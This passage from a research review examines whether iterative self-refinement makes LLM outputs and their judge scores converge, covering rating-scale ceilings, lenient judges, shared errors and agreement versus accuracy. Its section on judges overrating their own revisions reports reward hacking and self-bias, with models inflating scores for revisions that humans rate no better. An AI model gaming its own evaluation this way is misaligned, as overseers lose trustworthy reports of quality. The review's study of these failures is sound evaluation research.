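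The scoring scale may explain some or all of that change. GPT-5 had a written description for each whole number, which makes a score of 3 or 4 more likely than 3.4. If the true depths had an SD of 0.25 under both prompts, with a mean of 3.05 under one and 3.4 under the other, and GPT-5 rounded each to the nearest whole number, almost every essay in the first group would get a 3, while about a third of the second would get a 4. The SDs of the scores would then be 0.22 and 0.48, even though the true spreads were equal. The actual SDs were 0.20 under the minimal prompt and 0.37 under the structural one. The widening appeared on both topics, but rounding could cause that too. Rounding is less likely to explain the whole contraction in cohesion, where the SD fell by 45% to 53%, depending on the prompt.

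The structural prompt also made the essays 61% longer on average, while the other two prompts shortened them by about a tenth. Longer essays have more room for chains of reasoning, and the students' essays may have differed in how much material the model could extend.

### Several dimensions over several rounds

Studies that track multiple dimensions over more rounds give strong evidence that instructions change average scores. However, they plot these averages or the variation between tasks, so they don't show whether outputs for the same prompt become more alike.

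In the twelve-turn conversations of Javaji and colleagues, four models worked on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and mathematics. Requests for novelty made ideas more original in the early turns but less feasible over time. One conversation began with Claude Sonnet 4's proposal for swarms of tiny sensors that would map ocean currents. These are the ratings out of 10 that it got as the model kept trying to make it "more novel and surprising":

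| Turn | Idea | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensors that follow currents and gather their own energy | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | Engineered microbes with built-in sensors | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | Quantum-entangled organisms that form an ocean-wide mind | 9 | 1 |
| 12 | The ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography | 9 | 1 |

Both ratings stayed the same from the third turn to the last, although the text drifted from speculative science to allegory. A text can therefore keep changing while its scores stay steady. Under the opposite instruction, to make ideas more practical, Claude's ideas reached nearly perfect scores for feasibility and clarity by the eighth turn.

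Programming showed similar trade-offs. Repeated requests for faster code lowered the average pragmatism rating of Claude's programs (how well the size of a solution suits the problem) from 9.34 to 2.44. Requests for readable code raised the readability of GPT-OSS-20B's programs from 8.64 to 9.10.

In mathematics, asking for more detail on each step led to final accuracies of 74% to 82% for three of the models, while asking for a different method often left accuracy below 20%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, reached the 82% on problems chosen for their difficulty. When it was asked for more detail, only 1% of the phrases in its answers were new by the twelfth turn, so a large late improvement in its reasoning would be surprising. A Gemini model graded all twelve attempts together, so lenient or inconsistent grading may have contributed to the high score.

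In a more controlled test, *GIER* (Dewri, 2025) gave models written descriptions of faults to avoid. In each of five rounds, a model scored its latest answer against every description, explained the scores and revised the answer. One task was to select the sentences of a privacy policy that answered a user's question. GPT-4.1's recall, the share of relevant sentences it found, rose from 45% to 66%. But its precision, the share of its selected sentences that were relevant, fell from 68% to 53%.

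When Dewri removed the criterion against leaving things out and ran the process again, recall ended at roughly 34% and precision at roughly 72%. Removing one criterion reversed which dimension did well, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the difference. In another task, GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a scientific abstract supported a claim and quote the evidence. Over five rounds of revision, its recall of the evidence rose from 74% to 85%, but the accuracy of its decisions stayed at 92% throughout.

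The trade-off can also come from a loop's goal. *LOGOS* (Pi, Yang and Nguyen, 2025) used language models to label recurring themes in collections of texts such as podcast transcripts. Over ten rounds, the model relabelled each text with instructions to reuse existing labels where it could. Reusability, the share of labels that applied to at least one new text, gradually rose on all three collections. But the labels became less accurate and covered less of what mattered in each text, because general labels replaced specific ones. Overlap between labels stayed about the same.

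In these three studies, the dimension that the instructions favoured usually improved, often as another got worse. This supports the idea that the prompt explains differences in average scores. The main evidence on differences in spread is still the single round of essay revision, and its most striking result may be partly due to the scale.

### Information missing from the draft

A model can make a draft clearer using only the draft itself, but correcting a fact may require information that neither the draft nor the model contains. If several drafts fill the same gap with different guesses, revision can make them all equally clear while their accuracy still differs.

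*ASTRA* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on faults in telecoms equipment. It revises each report for up to five rounds, searching system logs, technical documents and past cases for missing details. A judge then compared 987 final reports with engineers' analyses and scored each report from 0 to 5. Clarity averaged 4.94 with an SD of 0.24, while accuracy averaged 2.63 with an SD of 0.90. Clarity scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to vary.

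Accuracy was lowest for hardware faults, at 2.03. Identifying their causes required readings from circuit boards and hardware test results, which the system could not access. Faults caused by missing requirements were easier to diagnose because the evidence was often in the fault report. This pattern suggests that missing information lowers accuracy, although hardware faults may also be harder for other reasons. The SDs measure spread across reports on different faults, so they don't show whether repeated reports on the same fault would agree.

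Missing information may also explain why programs often stopped working in Javaji and colleagues' study. After the first turn, the models no longer saw the original task, so they could lose a requirement and be unable to recover it. When told to maximise speed, Claude wrote programs that passed their tests on 90% of tasks at the first turn, but pass rates for the stronger models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Readability depends much less on the original task, and Claude's code still scored 7.25 out of 10 for it after twelve turns when Claude was told to make the code readable. To confirm this explanation, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the original task in every turn.

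A revision loop can supply some of the missing information, as laboratory feedback did in the study by Tacke and colleagues. Their results improved steadily for pig skin but not for rubber, so new information doesn't guarantee progress in every round.

Scores can also rise while necessary information is still missing. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (2025), Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers and revise it ten times. The advice drew on an analysis of yields, soil, weather and farming methods in 28 Japanese fields. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions on seven criteria.

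The average score rose by about a third, peaked in the third or fourth round and then declined, eventually falling below its starting point in the crop scientists' ratings. Conciseness declined from the start, as the model kept adding analyses. Scores for considering costs rose even though the data contained no prices or costs, which Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute to economic reasoning that had no basis in the data. Missing information may therefore limit an accuracy score when the judge can check the text against the facts, while a score for merely discussing a subject can rise with every unsupported claim.

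## How rating scales and judges can make scores bunch together

A rating scale has a highest and a lowest mark, so the average score limits how far apart the scores can be. If twenty texts average 4.8 out of 5, most must score near the top. Revision that raises the average can therefore narrow the spread of the scores even if the texts differ in quality as much as before.

### How the average limits the spread

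Bhatia and Davis (2000), in *A better bound on the variance*, gave a formula for this limit. Let $L$ be the lowest mark on the scale, $H$ the highest and $\mu$ the mean score. Every score $x$ lies between $L$ and $H$, so the product $(H-x)(x-L)$ is never negative. Its average over all the scores is $(H-\mu)(\mu-L) - \sigma^2$, which can't be negative either. Therefore

$$\sigma^2 \leq (H-\mu)(\mu-L)$$

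The variance reaches this upper limit only if every score is either the highest or the lowest mark. On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean of 4.8 would then require 95% fives and 5% ones. If the judge gives only whole marks, the variance also has a lower limit above zero, because a mean of 4.8 needs at least two different marks. The variance is smallest with 80% fives and 20% fours.

| Mean on a 1–5 scale | Largest possible SD | Smallest possible SD with whole marks |
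|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| 4.8 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

For pass-or-fail results, with $L = 0$ and $H = 1$, the variance always equals the limit, $p(1-p)$. On a graded scale, scores with the same mean can usually have different spreads, but the range of possible spreads shrinks to zero as the mean approaches the top of the scale.

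The final versions of the ten abstracts in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* averaged 5.0, the top mark, for clarity, conciseness and style, which left no spread in those scores. The original versions averaged 3.9 for conciseness and 3.5 for style. If the judge used whole marks, those averages imply SDs of at least 0.3 and 0.5, so both spreads had to fall. Clarity started at an average of 4.0, so all ten abstracts may have scored 4, with no spread to lose. The final SD of zero doesn't show whether the abstracts became equally good or still differed in quality but were all good enough for a 5. Technical fidelity averaged 5.0 from the start, so its scores could not have shown an improvement.

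By contrast, the ceiling does not explain why cohesion scores bunched together in the essays that Inoshita and colleagues studied. After the minimal revision, the SD fell by more than half, from 0.47 for the students' originals to 0.22. The mean after revision was 4.09, which permits an SD of up to 1.68. That limit is 15% lower than the 1.97 for the originals.

Scoring in whole marks doesn't explain the narrower spread either, if the judge rounds consistently. Suppose the revised essays' true cohesion still had an SD of 0.47 around a mean of 4.09. If GPT-5 rounded each value to the nearest whole mark, about 70% of the essays would get a 4, 19% a 5 and 11% a 3, giving an SD of about 0.54. Rounded scores would have an SD of 0.22 only if the true SD were about 0.24. The remaining possibility is that GPT-5 gives a 4 to almost any essay with tidy connectives, including essays that a careful reader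 would rate 3 or 5.

### Judges that give polished texts the same mark

Many judges do use their marks this loosely. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark of how well judge models help other models improve their answers. In one task, a judge rated ten answers to the same question from 1 to 5. Judges often gave a large share of the ten a 4 or 5, and the most lenient ones consistently gave all ten the same mark. The tied answers differed so much in quality that a user choosing among them could get anything from an extremely poor answer to nearly the best available.

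These judges are now old and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. A longer scale also does not always help. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10, especially the larger one. The difference in spread therefore came entirely from the judges.

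Some of the missing detail may be in the probabilities a judge model assigns to each possible mark, which are lost when it reports a single mark. Suppose it gives one text a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 95% chance of a 4 and a 5% chance of a 5. Both texts get a 4, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.05. *JudgeMoE* (2026) compared ways of combining judges' scores. Using only the reported marks gave an average rank correlation with quality of 0.26, and adding the weighted averages raised it to 0.37.

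In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the internal states of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as the models scored summaries. They used a few dozen features of those states to train simple predictors of experts' ratings. The predictors usually agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did. Two revised texts with the same score may therefore differ in ways that appear in the judge model's internal states.

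*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that model judges compress the scale when they mark essays with a rubric. This compression does not by itself make revision seem to narrow the spread more than it does. If a judge halved every difference between texts, it would halve the SD both before and after revision, and the proportional fall would be unchanged. A judge exaggerates the narrowing when it separates rough texts well and polished ones badly, because revision turns rough texts into polished ones.

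*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) found that a judge model separated raw from refined outputs more sharply than a person did. The task was to improve the readability of decompiled code, which is code that software reconstructs from a finished program. A human rater who didn't know the study's hypotheses gave 20 raw samples an average of 3.00 for usefulness and their refined versions 4.25. The judge also nearly always preferred the refined version, but the gap between its ratings was 2.8 times as large. Almost all of the disagreement was about the raw code. With only one human rater, the study can't establish who was right. But if the judge was too harsh on rough code, its scores would exaggerate the initial spread in a mixture of rough and tidy drafts, and revision would appear to narrow that spread more than it had.

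Scores for different quality dimensions can also bunch together because of a halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of a text influences each score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that asking for each dimension in a separate call halved this effect in essay scoring. The ten abstracts reached 5.0 for clarity, conciseness and style, and these three scores may partly reflect the same favourable impression.

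### Tables that sort drafts by their first score

Studies of revision often divide drafts into weak, middling and strong groups and show the groups drawing together. Judge noise can produce such a table without any revision. In the earlier example of regression toward the mean, a judge scored unchanged texts twice. Sorting those texts into thirds by their first score gives these averages:

| Group | First scoring | Second scoring |
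|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 49 | 53 |
| Middle third | 60 | 60 |
| Highest third | 71 | 67 |

The gap between the average scores of the top and bottom groups shrinks from 22 points to 14, but the overall SD stays at 10 because the scores within each group spread out. The typical SD within a group rises from about 4.5 to 8.2, which a table of group averages doesn't show.

If the texts are sorted by their second score instead, the three groups appear to move apart over time. Researchers can use this as a check, because a real contraction should still show in the overall SD whichever score defines the groups. Another solution is to score every first draft twice, using one score to form the groups and the other as the baseline for measuring change. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the group averages no longer contain the error that helped put a text in its group.

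Judge noise probably had a tiny effect on the cohesion scores in the essay study. At the low level Inoshita and colleagues measured, it would have narrowed the 1.40-point gap between the top and bottom thirds by about 0.01, while the actual gap fell to 0.05. Average noise would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.81-point fall among the 34 most original essays. Noise could explain more if those essays were among the few that GPT-5 scored very inconsistently, with repeated scores varying by up to about 40% of their mean. These figures understate the total error because repeated scorings of an essay share any bias caused by its particular wording.

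### Judges that overrate their own revisions

A judge's errors can also grow as a loop proceeds. Two studies from 2024 showed this with the models of the time.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured self-bias, the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the output's true quality. In their translation test, each text started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, with a minimum score of −25. The model kept a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. To check the scores, a graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba for each of three models before revision and again after ten rounds. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and none of the three models' translations had measurably improved.

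In one example, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes, but GPT-4's translation was about four rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed the phrasing but kept the mistake. The score GPT-4 gave the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

Selection explains part of this, because a model that chooses among texts by its own scores favours the ones it overrates. Xu and colleagues showed this without revision by letting a model pick its best translation from a growing set. Llama-2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32. The researchers also found that revision made translations more fluent and easier to understand, but not more accurate.

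The other study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the revision loop itself distorts the judge's scores. Reward hacking means raising a score without raising the quality it is supposed to measure. One model acted as both author and judge, revising 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge in the loop could see earlier versions and feedback, while a second copy of the judge saw one essay at a time. Human raters also saw one essay at a time. Three of them scored each essay, and none saw two versions of the same one.

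With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge's scores started close to the human scores and then rose well above them, and the human scores fell in the last round. The copy that saw single essays gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. Human ratings kept rising along with the in-loop judge's only for grammar and punctuation. The gap between the in-loop judge's scores and the human scores was widest when the author and judge had seen the same three earlier versions, and it was not statistically significant when they had seen different amounts of history. The problem was milder with GPT-4.

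Neither study reported how the spread of scores changed, but the formula for the limit suggests that it would shrink if every text's score drifted towards the top. In the translation test, if a model ended up giving all its translations a 0, the top score, the scores would have no spread, even if half the translations still wrongly said that the mice caught diabetes.

Using a separate model as critic doesn't guarantee better revisions. In another JETTS task, a judge model criticised an answer and a different model revised it, up to nine times. Zhou and colleagues found that revising with any judge's critiques didn't reliably beat both taking the model's most likely answer and choosing among ten fresh ones. They read more than 100 of the revisions and repeatedly saw judges give high scores to wrong answers that were easy to follow, so the errors survived. Judges also repeatedly complained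 about trivial style points in correct answers, which sometimes led the reviser to introduce errors. A loop with such a critic would pull answers towards a common style and leave their correctness uneven.

### When rubric scores and comparisons disagree

A judge's scores can stay close together because the judge does not detect what changed. In *Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026), an AI agent writes short explainer videos as computer code and rewrites its own playbook, the written instructions for making them. Lin tested one rewrite by having a judge model compare videos made with the old and new playbooks on eight topics. The judge preferred the new video in 11 of 12 votes on the topics used to develop the playbook and in 8 of 12 on fresh topics, but its rubric scores moved by only half a point.

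Lin then had the videos judged about 170 more times. The rubric scores were very stable, with a typical SD of 1.3 for the same video on a scale from 20 to 100. The new videos scored 0.8 points higher on average, which could easily be chance. The comparisons were repeatable too, but the judge chose whichever video it saw second 81% of the time. The new video won all 48 votes when it came second and 14 of 24 when it came first. Each topic had three votes with alternating order, and the new video had been second in two of them.

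Neither method detected the changes in content. Lin read the scripts and counted thirteen facts that appeared only in the old videos and six that appeared only in the new ones. For example, the new video about the seasons omitted the fact that the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. The judge was given only still frames and a summary of the storyboard. Low judge noise therefore didn't show that the measurement was good, and two videos with nearly equal rubric scores could differ in how much they taught.

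### Ten rounds of advice for rice farmers

The rice-farming study by Yamaguchi and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge can change the conclusion about a refinement loop. The crop scientists and the models rated every version on a scale of 1 to 7, in random order and without seeing its round number.

| Judges | First draft | Best round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
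| Models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The scientists' ratings fell by 2.3 points from their peak, and the models' by only 1.0. The scientists rated the last version lower than the first draft, while the models rated it higher. A researcher with only the model ratings would conclude that ten rounds of revision had been worthwhile.

The scores for considering costs also show how judges can agree without good reason. In round 9, the models' average was 6.93. With 14 judges giving whole marks, this means that 13 gave a 7 and one gave a 6. They were rewarding economic claims that had no basis in the data. Agreement between judges about one text differs from a narrow spread between texts, but this case shows how a scale's ceiling can make weak evidence look certain.

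### Whether blind, separate or human judges solve the problem

These faults may come from badly designed evaluations, and a judge outside the revision loop might avoid them. The essay experiment supports this, because GPT-3.5 stopped inflating its scores when it saw one essay at a time. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) also warns that seeing prior scores compromises a judge's independence. Hiding the history is easy and removes at least one source of error.

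The 14 model judges in the rice study worked in separate conversations and didn't know which round they were rating, yet as a group they still rated every criterion higher than the scientists did, by 1.4 to 2.3 points. They were better at ranking the rounds, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.90, and their average score peaked within one round of the scientists' on all seven criteria and overall. Blind model judges may therefore be good enough to decide when to stop revising. Measuring whether the spread has narrowed is harder, because it depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

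Separating the judge from the writer also seems to help. Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the advice, was the worst of the 14 at finding the scientists' preferred round. It came within one round on only one of the eight measures, compared with seven for Gemini 3.0 Pro. This is a single case, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a weak judge of farming advice, but it suggests that the problems of 2024 had not gone away in the next generation of models.

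However, models differ in how harshly they score. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays, and the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Moving to a newer version of a model shifted its scores by up to 133 points. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. Calibrating a judge against 30 to 100 essays that people had already scored removed most of the correctable error, mainly the constant offset. Removing an offset corrects the average but leaves the SD unchanged, so it can't fix a misleading spread.

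A judge's information may matter more than its independence. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' self-feedback with error reports from a program that had access to a correct translation. The reports located and classified the errors without correcting them. Bias fell, and all three models' translations improved over five rounds. In the example about the diabetic mice, GPT-4 got the meaning right by the second revision.

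*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges that had no correct answer to consult. The judges rated 1,920 programs whose unit-test results the researchers already knew. Changing one word in the instructions, from a strict to a lenient framing, made Llama and Mistral judges switch from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. Asking a judge to write its own solution first reduced over-acceptance only if the judge could solve the problem, and it made the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, perform worse.

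The best argument for including human judges is that they noticed the decline in both the college essays and the farming advice. But they share some of the same weaknesses. The crop scientists' scores for considering costs also rose over the rounds, to 4.5 in the last one, even though the list of variables they received before rating included no economic data.

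## Whether a narrower spread is evidence of correctness

Suppose a team revises twenty drafts, sees their scores draw together, and has no answer key. The team might reason as follows:

1. Drafts for the same prompt differ because each contains its own random errors.
2. Revision makes the drafts more alike.
3. So revision removes errors.

Inferring correctness from a narrower spread rests on the unstated assumption that the differences that disappear are errors. But correct drafts can differ in many harmless ways, and a mistake that appears in every draft creates no difference between them.

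### The case for the inference

For some kinds of measurement, a narrower spread is good evidence of correctness. If twenty people measure a table with an accurate tape, their readings differ mostly because of small slips, and a more careful method that brings the readings together probably also brings them closer to the true length. Language models make slips too, such as getting a digit wrong in one sample and right in the next. This is one reason the majority answer from many samples is usually better than a single answer.

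People's answers can also become more alike and more accurate at the same time. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to rate how positive film reviews were on a scale from 1 to 10, then to reconsider a rating that they or someone else had given. The average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when everyone agrees, rose from 0.82 to 0.89. Agreement and accuracy also rose on a mathematics task and a task about the order of events. Some of the extra agreement may have come from seeing other people's answers.

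The best evidence of this kind for language models comes from *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, was given ten rounds to make text less toxic and five rounds to answer multiple-choice questions that test for social stereotypes. Each round repeated a general instruction, such as to avoid stereotypes, without pointing out any particular fault. Toxicity fell for about six rounds, then levelled off. Performance on the stereotype questions reached its best level in the first round and stayed there.

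The model's uncertainty fell in both tasks. When it generated text, its possible outputs varied less in meaning, and when it answered multiple-choice questions, it gave more of its probability to one option. Calibration error, which for multiple-choice answers is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, also fell.

Together, these two falls are good evidence of improvement on the multiple-choice questions. If average confidence rises from 70% to 95% while the calibration error falls from 10 percentage points to 2, accuracy must have been at most 80% before and at least 93% after. But researchers need an answer key to calculate the calibration error, and the team with the twenty drafts has none. Without one, the same rise in confidence is compatible with any change in accuracy.

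Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why the calibration result matters. They gave the model immoral instructions in every round and tracked a measure of toxicity in its internal states. The measure converged with or without these instructions, but it converged at a more toxic level with them.

A moral instruction also tells the model what to aim for, while an instruction to be correct doesn't supply facts the model lacks. Liu and colleagues left reasoning tasks out of their analysis because researchers still disagree about whether self-correction works on such tasks.

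### Errors that every draft shares

A shared error is a mistake that most samples from a model have in common, so that agreement does not reveal it. To see how much damage one can do, suppose the task is to estimate a quantity whose true value, $\theta$, is 100. If the estimates have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average squared error is

$$E[(x-\theta)^2] = (\mu-\theta)^2 + \sigma^2$$

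The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the error that the estimates share on average. The second is the variance.

| | Mean | SD | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 98 | 12 | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| Revised drafts | 85 | 2 | 225 | 4 | 229 |

The revised estimates have a 55% higher squared error than the first drafts, even though they look far more reliable. With an SD of 2, they would be more accurate than the first drafts only if their mean were less than 12 points from the truth. Averaging would also remove most of the first drafts' error. The mean of twenty independent first drafts has an expected squared error of 4 + 144/20, or 11.2. For twenty revised drafts the figure is still 225.2, because averaging doesn't reduce bias.

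Shared errors are common in practice. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked nine Qwen and Llama models trivia and science questions. Whenever a model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Repeated sampling therefore exposes a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

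Tan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting wrong answers on four smaller models. One method, semantic entropy, treats an answer as suspicious if repeated samples vary in meaning. They scored each method by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

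Much of that drop follows from the definition, since methods that look for variation can't detect errors that never vary. But methods that didn't rely on variation also did worse. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones, even when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

Independent samples can still agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives wrong answer B to a question 60% of the time, right answer A 30% of the time, and other answers the remaining 10%. With 50 samples, B will almost always win a majority vote, and taking more samples makes that outcome more certain. If revision then changes every draft to the model's most common answer, agreement rises from 60% to 100% and accuracy falls from 30% to zero.

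Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers such preferences explain. They inferred a model's preferences on each question from some runs, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the agreement among the simulated votes with the agreement in a held-out run. For models in the GPT-4.1 family, the simulated votes reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open-weight models they reproduced nearly all of it.

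The GPT-4.1 data came from many people using their own prompts, while the open-weight models ran under one fixed procedure, so the difference may not be due to the models. The study doesn't explain where the preferences come from. Still, it gives a simple reason why twenty drafts can contain the same mistake: the same preference affects each response.

### Right-or-wrong scores

For right-or-wrong scores, the variance $p(1-p)$ depends only on how far accuracy is from 50%:

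| Change in accuracy | Change in variance |
|---|---|
| 80% → 95% | 0.160 → 0.048 |
| 20% → 5% | 0.160 → 0.048 |
| 20% → 80% | 0.160 → 0.160 |
| 42.2% → 50.3% | 0.244 → 0.250 |

The variance falls by the same amount in the first two rows, although accuracy improves greatly in one and collapses in the other. The last row uses the average accuracies before and after Self-Refine in the comparison by Zou and colleagues, where revision helped and the variance rose. An improvement reduces the variance only if it leaves accuracy further from 50% than it was at the start. If accuracy starts at 20%, it has to pass 80% before the variance drops below its original value.

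In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if it met every item on a checklist. When Claude Opus 4.1 was told which items it had failed, its pass rate rose from 18.7% to 81.7% in one round, but the variance across the 1,000 problems only fell from 0.152 to 0.150. When GPT-4.1 revised without hints, its pass rate fell from 23.4% to 21.8% over four rounds, and the variance fell from 0.179 to 0.170. These figures pool different problems, but the variance of repeated answers to a single prompt is calculated the same way.

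Anyone who can calculate this variance from a verifier's results already has the accuracy, which measures correctness directly. Without a verifier, a team can see only how much the answers agree, which is not the same as how little their scores vary.

### How much narrowing should change an estimate

A sign is strong evidence for a claim if it appears much more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two frequencies is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the spread narrows in 90% of the cases where revision improves accuracy, and in 80% of the cases where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, and

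$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

If the team thought improvement was 50% likely, the odds were 1 to 1. Seeing the spread narrow raises the odds to 1.125 to 1, a probability of 53%. A spread that failed to narrow would be stronger evidence. With the same figures, its likelihood ratio would be 0.10 / 0.20, which would lower the estimate to 33%.

The 90% and 80% figures are invented. Measuring the real rates would take many refinement loops with known changes in both spread and accuracy. In the paired comparison of reward functions in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the SD fell in all six cases, while the mean rose in five and fell in one. Six related cases are far too few to estimate a ratio, but in these six, narrowing didn't distinguish the successes from the failure.

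Researchers have much better data on agreement between a model's unrevised answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course. These contributors drew 50 answers per question from three GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from the AIME mathematics competition. Agreement always correlated positively with the majority answer being right, but the correlations were modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

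The table shows GPQA results. High agreement means at least 80% of the 50 answers were the same. The likelihood ratio in the last column, calculated from the second and fourth columns, is the odds that a high-agreement answer is right divided by the odds for all answers.

| Model | Majority answer right | Share with high agreement | Wrong despite high agreement | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
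| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the least informative. Knowing that at least 80% of its answers matched raised the chance that the majority answer was right from 48% to only 52%. The ratios are imprecise. The same calculation gives ratios of 1.3 and 1.4 for two other batches of questions that GPT-4.1 mini answered without step-by-step prompting.

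Ding had no record of the exact model versions, so he repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both got 48% right, but their average agreement was 89% and 82%, respectively. Ding again found overconfidence at the top of the range in an exploratory test of three Claude models, the most recent of which was Claude Opus 4.7.

The error rates would be much lower for a model that does better on these questions. Gemini 3 Flash got 90% of the GPQA questions right in an experiment in *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026). Most answers on which such a model agrees with itself would be right even if agreement were unrelated to correctness, because nearly all its answers are right.

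### Whether revision adds right answers

If the differences that revision removes are errors, revision should also produce more correct answers. Revision without help seldom did so on RefineBench. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models from 2025 or earlier, and pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points from the first answer to the fifth. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final pass rate, at 31.3%. There were exceptions in some subjects, such as law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points.

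The models could revise well if they were given a list of what the answer needed. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist, without saying which items it had failed, its final pass rate was 75.8%. Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2% with the checklist and 4.6% without it. Although a checklist gives away part of the answer, these results suggest that the unaided models had often stopped improving because they couldn't identify what was missing.

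DeepSeek-R1's results on the same benchmark got worse before they settled. By a more lenient measure than full passes, 45% of its first answers were correct, then 44% of the second and 33% of the third. After that, nearly all results stayed the same between rounds. Someone who looked only at the later rounds might have mistaken this stability for success.

Even when revision raises accuracy, the gain may come only from having a second try. Tao and colleagues tested this by having five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, answer each question again with or without their first answer in view. They repeated the experiment ten times.

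On the mathematics task, which was to match an answer to the reasoning behind it, no model did significantly better when it could see its first answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly worse, getting 80.9% right compared with 82.9% when it answered afresh. On the task about the order of events, the same model got 54.8% right when it could see its first answer and 53.0% when it answered afresh. This was the only significant gain, and the paper's summary of the tests omits it. On the film ratings, all five models did worse when they could see their first answer, with squared errors 8% to 29% higher.

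For each mathematics question, Tao and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of several fresh explanations to find the model's typical one. With all five models, the revised explanations were closer to this typical explanation than the first ones. The explanations had therefore become more alike in meaning without the answers becoming more accurate. People's explanations moved slightly away from the typical one, while their accuracy rose from 83% to 88%.

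The prompt probably made the models look worse than necessary, because it presented the first answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues told the models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less often and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some.

Results from two newer models also give reason to doubt the second premise, that revision makes outputs more alike. On the mathematics task, revision lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. The SD of overall accuracy across five runs rose from 0.27 to 0.50 points for GPT-5-mini and from 0.35 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2. With so few runs, the increases in SD could be due to chance, but there was no sign of narrowing.

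### Revising a draft or solving the problem again

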